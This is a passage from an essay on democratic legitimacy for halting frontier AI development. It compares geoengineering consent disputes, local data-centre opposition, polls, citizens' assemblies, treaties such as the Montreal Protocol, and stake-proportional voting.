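If people near a site can refuse on behalf of the world, they can presumably also consent on its behalf. A company that needs a host can then keep asking until somebody agrees. Researchers who sprayed seawater to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef first got the agreement of the area's Indigenous owners, and a community observer took part. In Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, one of two Haida band councils approved an experiment that put iron into the ocean, although many Haida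 people opposed it.

### Geoengineering after SCoPEx

Harvard still studies solar geoengineering, and others went ahead with outdoor experiments. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it planned to stop such experiments. The company moved to Nevada and California. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* reports more than 160 balloons since February 2023, while DW gives the company's own figure of 213.

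Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has much more money. It has raised $75 million since 2023 and wants to use tiny silica particles, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). The table also includes two public projects listed in Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

| Organisation | What it has done | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
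| Make Sunsets | Released more than 140 kg of sulphur dioxide | 13 months of cash left in December 2026 |
| Stardust Solutions | Tested measuring equipment outdoors, using materials such as air-show smoke | Reportedly no current plans for outdoor tests |
| ARIA, a British government research agency | Committed £57 million in 2025 | Funding 26 projects until 2029, with a few small outdoor experiments |
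| University of Washington | Sprayed salt water from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, in 2024 | No announced plans to resume after the city council halted the experiment |

The figure for Make Sunsets' cash comes from *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). The company's 140 kg is also negligible beside the millions of tons the Mount Pinatubo eruption put into the atmosphere. The balloons have not cooled the planet, but the company launched them without anything like the consent the Saami Council demanded.

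These ventures don't prove that the Saami objection drove research into private hands, since their founders had their own reasons for starting. But SCoPEx was unusually easy to stop because it was open to scrutiny. It had an outside advisory committee and a university's reputation to protect. SRM360's *Stardust* notes that Stardust did not originally reveal its outdoor activity to the public, and *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes how the company has since written its own safety guidelines. Local vetoes over AI could likewise stop open developers more easily than secretive ones, because letting outsiders inspect a developer's plans gives opponents more to object to.

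*Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) concludes from SCoPEx that setting standardised or central rules in advance could reduce such conflicts. UC Santa Cruz, where Jinnah works, says the committee's difficulties showed that governing experiments case by case was inadequate. Meanwhile the field has grown. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit in Reykjavik in October, a few years after hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding.

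### Refusing data centres

Frontier developers need local permission for the data centres that hold their chips. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the firm's total for all of 2025 as $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

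State politicians responded by filing more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposing statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a ban.

The dollar totals are a poor measure of how much computing power opponents have kept from frontier developers. They count delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so a $2 billion data centre that opens six months late adds as much as one that is never built. Also, many data centres run websites or store files and are not used to train frontier models.

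Opponents mostly object to local costs. Fortune quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, as saying that the utility's customers, not the developer, pay for infrastructure improvements. Residents have a strong claim to decide about their own bills, water and land, but that doesn't mean they represent everyone a model might harm. A developer can also meet their objections by paying for the power lines, and then train the same model.

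A project can also continue elsewhere. In August 2025 Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a proposed data centre. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed less water. Microsoft withdrew a proposal in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn and said it would look for another site in the area. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* describes local opposition as starting to affect both where and whether the industry can build. Data Center Watch's totals do not separate these effects, and two cases can't show how often projects move. If they move to poorer towns that need the tax revenue, a richer town's refusal only shifts the local burdens to them.

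States have more power than towns because they can control access to electricity. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. Such a pause delays data centres waiting for a connection, but it doesn't shut down those already running. It doesn't apply in other states or countries, and a developer that builds its own power station may not need the grid. Grid officials' job is to protect the electricity supply, so they would have little reason to maintain a pause once there was enough power.

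Refusing data centres is still the best local way to slow frontier AI, since no developer can train a large model without them. To slow development, refusals would have to be common enough to leave developers short of sites everywhere, and the people refusing would mostly be worried about their electricity bills.

### Polls and citizens' assemblies

A government could claim a broader mandate for a halt if most of its citizens wanted one. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superhuman AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. In that poll, 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI under those conditions with people who would always reject it.

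In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25% would oppose it. A temporary pause differs from a ban on superintelligence, so the two polls don't show that support has grown.

Americans are also more suspicious of AI than people in many other countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Someone can like translation software and still fear superintelligence, but the views of most Americans don't show what most Indonesians want.

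Polls usually record what people think before they have heard much about the alternatives. A citizens' assembly tries to correct this by choosing members by lottery, giving them evidence from several sides and letting them deliberate. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, but the authority to make the necessary constitutional change lay with voters, about 66% of whom approved it in a referendum the following year.

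The world has no equivalent referendum. In 2021 a Global Assembly of about 100 people, chosen by lottery from many countries, prepared a declaration for the UN climate talks in Glasgow, but governments had no duty to follow it. A lottery of that size also tends to miss small peoples. A people that makes up 0.1% of the world's population, about 8 million, would have no member in the assembly roughly 90% of the time, and the Saami are far fewer. Organisers could reserve seats for such groups, but someone would have to choose which groups get them.

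### National laws and treaties

A national parliament, unlike a town council, has power over the developers within its borders, and it doesn't need the world's permission to stop them. A clinic in Nairobi may have a reasonable claim to keep a tool its patients rely on, but it has no right to make an American company train a new model. A law that halts only a country's own developers is therefore easier to justify than an agreement that forces other countries to stop, though it leaves foreign developers free to continue.

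Treaties could close that gap, but existing ones do little. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow climate geoengineering, except in small studies, until there was adequate science and regulation. The request was not binding, and the United States, where Make Sunsets launches its balloons, never joined the convention. The EPA knows of no country that has explicitly banned solar geoengineering. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but it leaves that judgement to each party and doesn't cover training as such.

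### Whether a halt would let a few states rule the rest

A global halt would depend mainly on the few states that have frontier developers or control the supply of advanced chips. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and enforced it on everyone else, they would be deciding for countries such as Nigeria and Brazil, and they might keep their lead permanently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and any other country that joins must forgo nuclear weapons. India has long refused to join because it considers this discriminatory.

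Pause advocates can answer that a few companies already decide for everyone else, with even less authority. Nobody in Nigeria or Brazil voted for OpenAI's directors. Governments can also lift a mistaken halt, but nobody could reverse a catastrophe. Still, if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do, some people would die waiting for a cure before the halt was lifted.

The reply shows that the present arrangement has no better mandate, but that doesn't give Washington and Beijing one. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a partial model. If its parties can't reach consensus on tighter limits, they can adopt them by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Richer countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. An AI treaty could let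 a halt expire unless it won a similar double majority, and could require richer countries to pay for poorer countries' access to existing models.

Ozone was an easier problem because a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available. The countries with frontier developers might also refuse to join a treaty under which others could outvote them, and without them even a fair vote would not stop any training.

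### Whether those harmed most should have the greater say

Critics such as Bender and Gebru want the people most affected to have a larger part in decisions about AI, so giving every country or person an equal vote would not satisfy them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) defends a general version of this idea, that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it.

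Suppose a project would take 50 units of welfare from each of ten people and give one unit to each of 1,000 others. With one vote per person, it passes by 1,000 to 10. If votes are proportional to stakes, it still passes, by 1,000 to 500. If each of the ten would lose 200 units instead, the weighted vote rejects it by 2,000 to 1,000. Weighted voting protects a minority from serious harm without letting it veto every project that would harm it slightly. However, there is no agreed way to measure such stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

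Frontier AI also harms different people in different ways. Workers who filter violent material out of models' outputs suffer now, artists may lose commissions, and residents near a data centre may pay more for electricity. If the danger is extinction, everyone could die, so the rule comes close to giving everybody an equal vote. People harmed by refusal count too, including patients who might have lived longer with a better model.

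The case for a greater say is therefore strongest where the harms of AI development fall mainly on one group. Workers who filter outputs could have a veto over their working conditions, and residents could have one over a data centre next door. Their suffering is also a good reason to reserve seats for them in any body that decides whether anyone may train the next model, but it doesn't entitle them to make that decision for the whole world.
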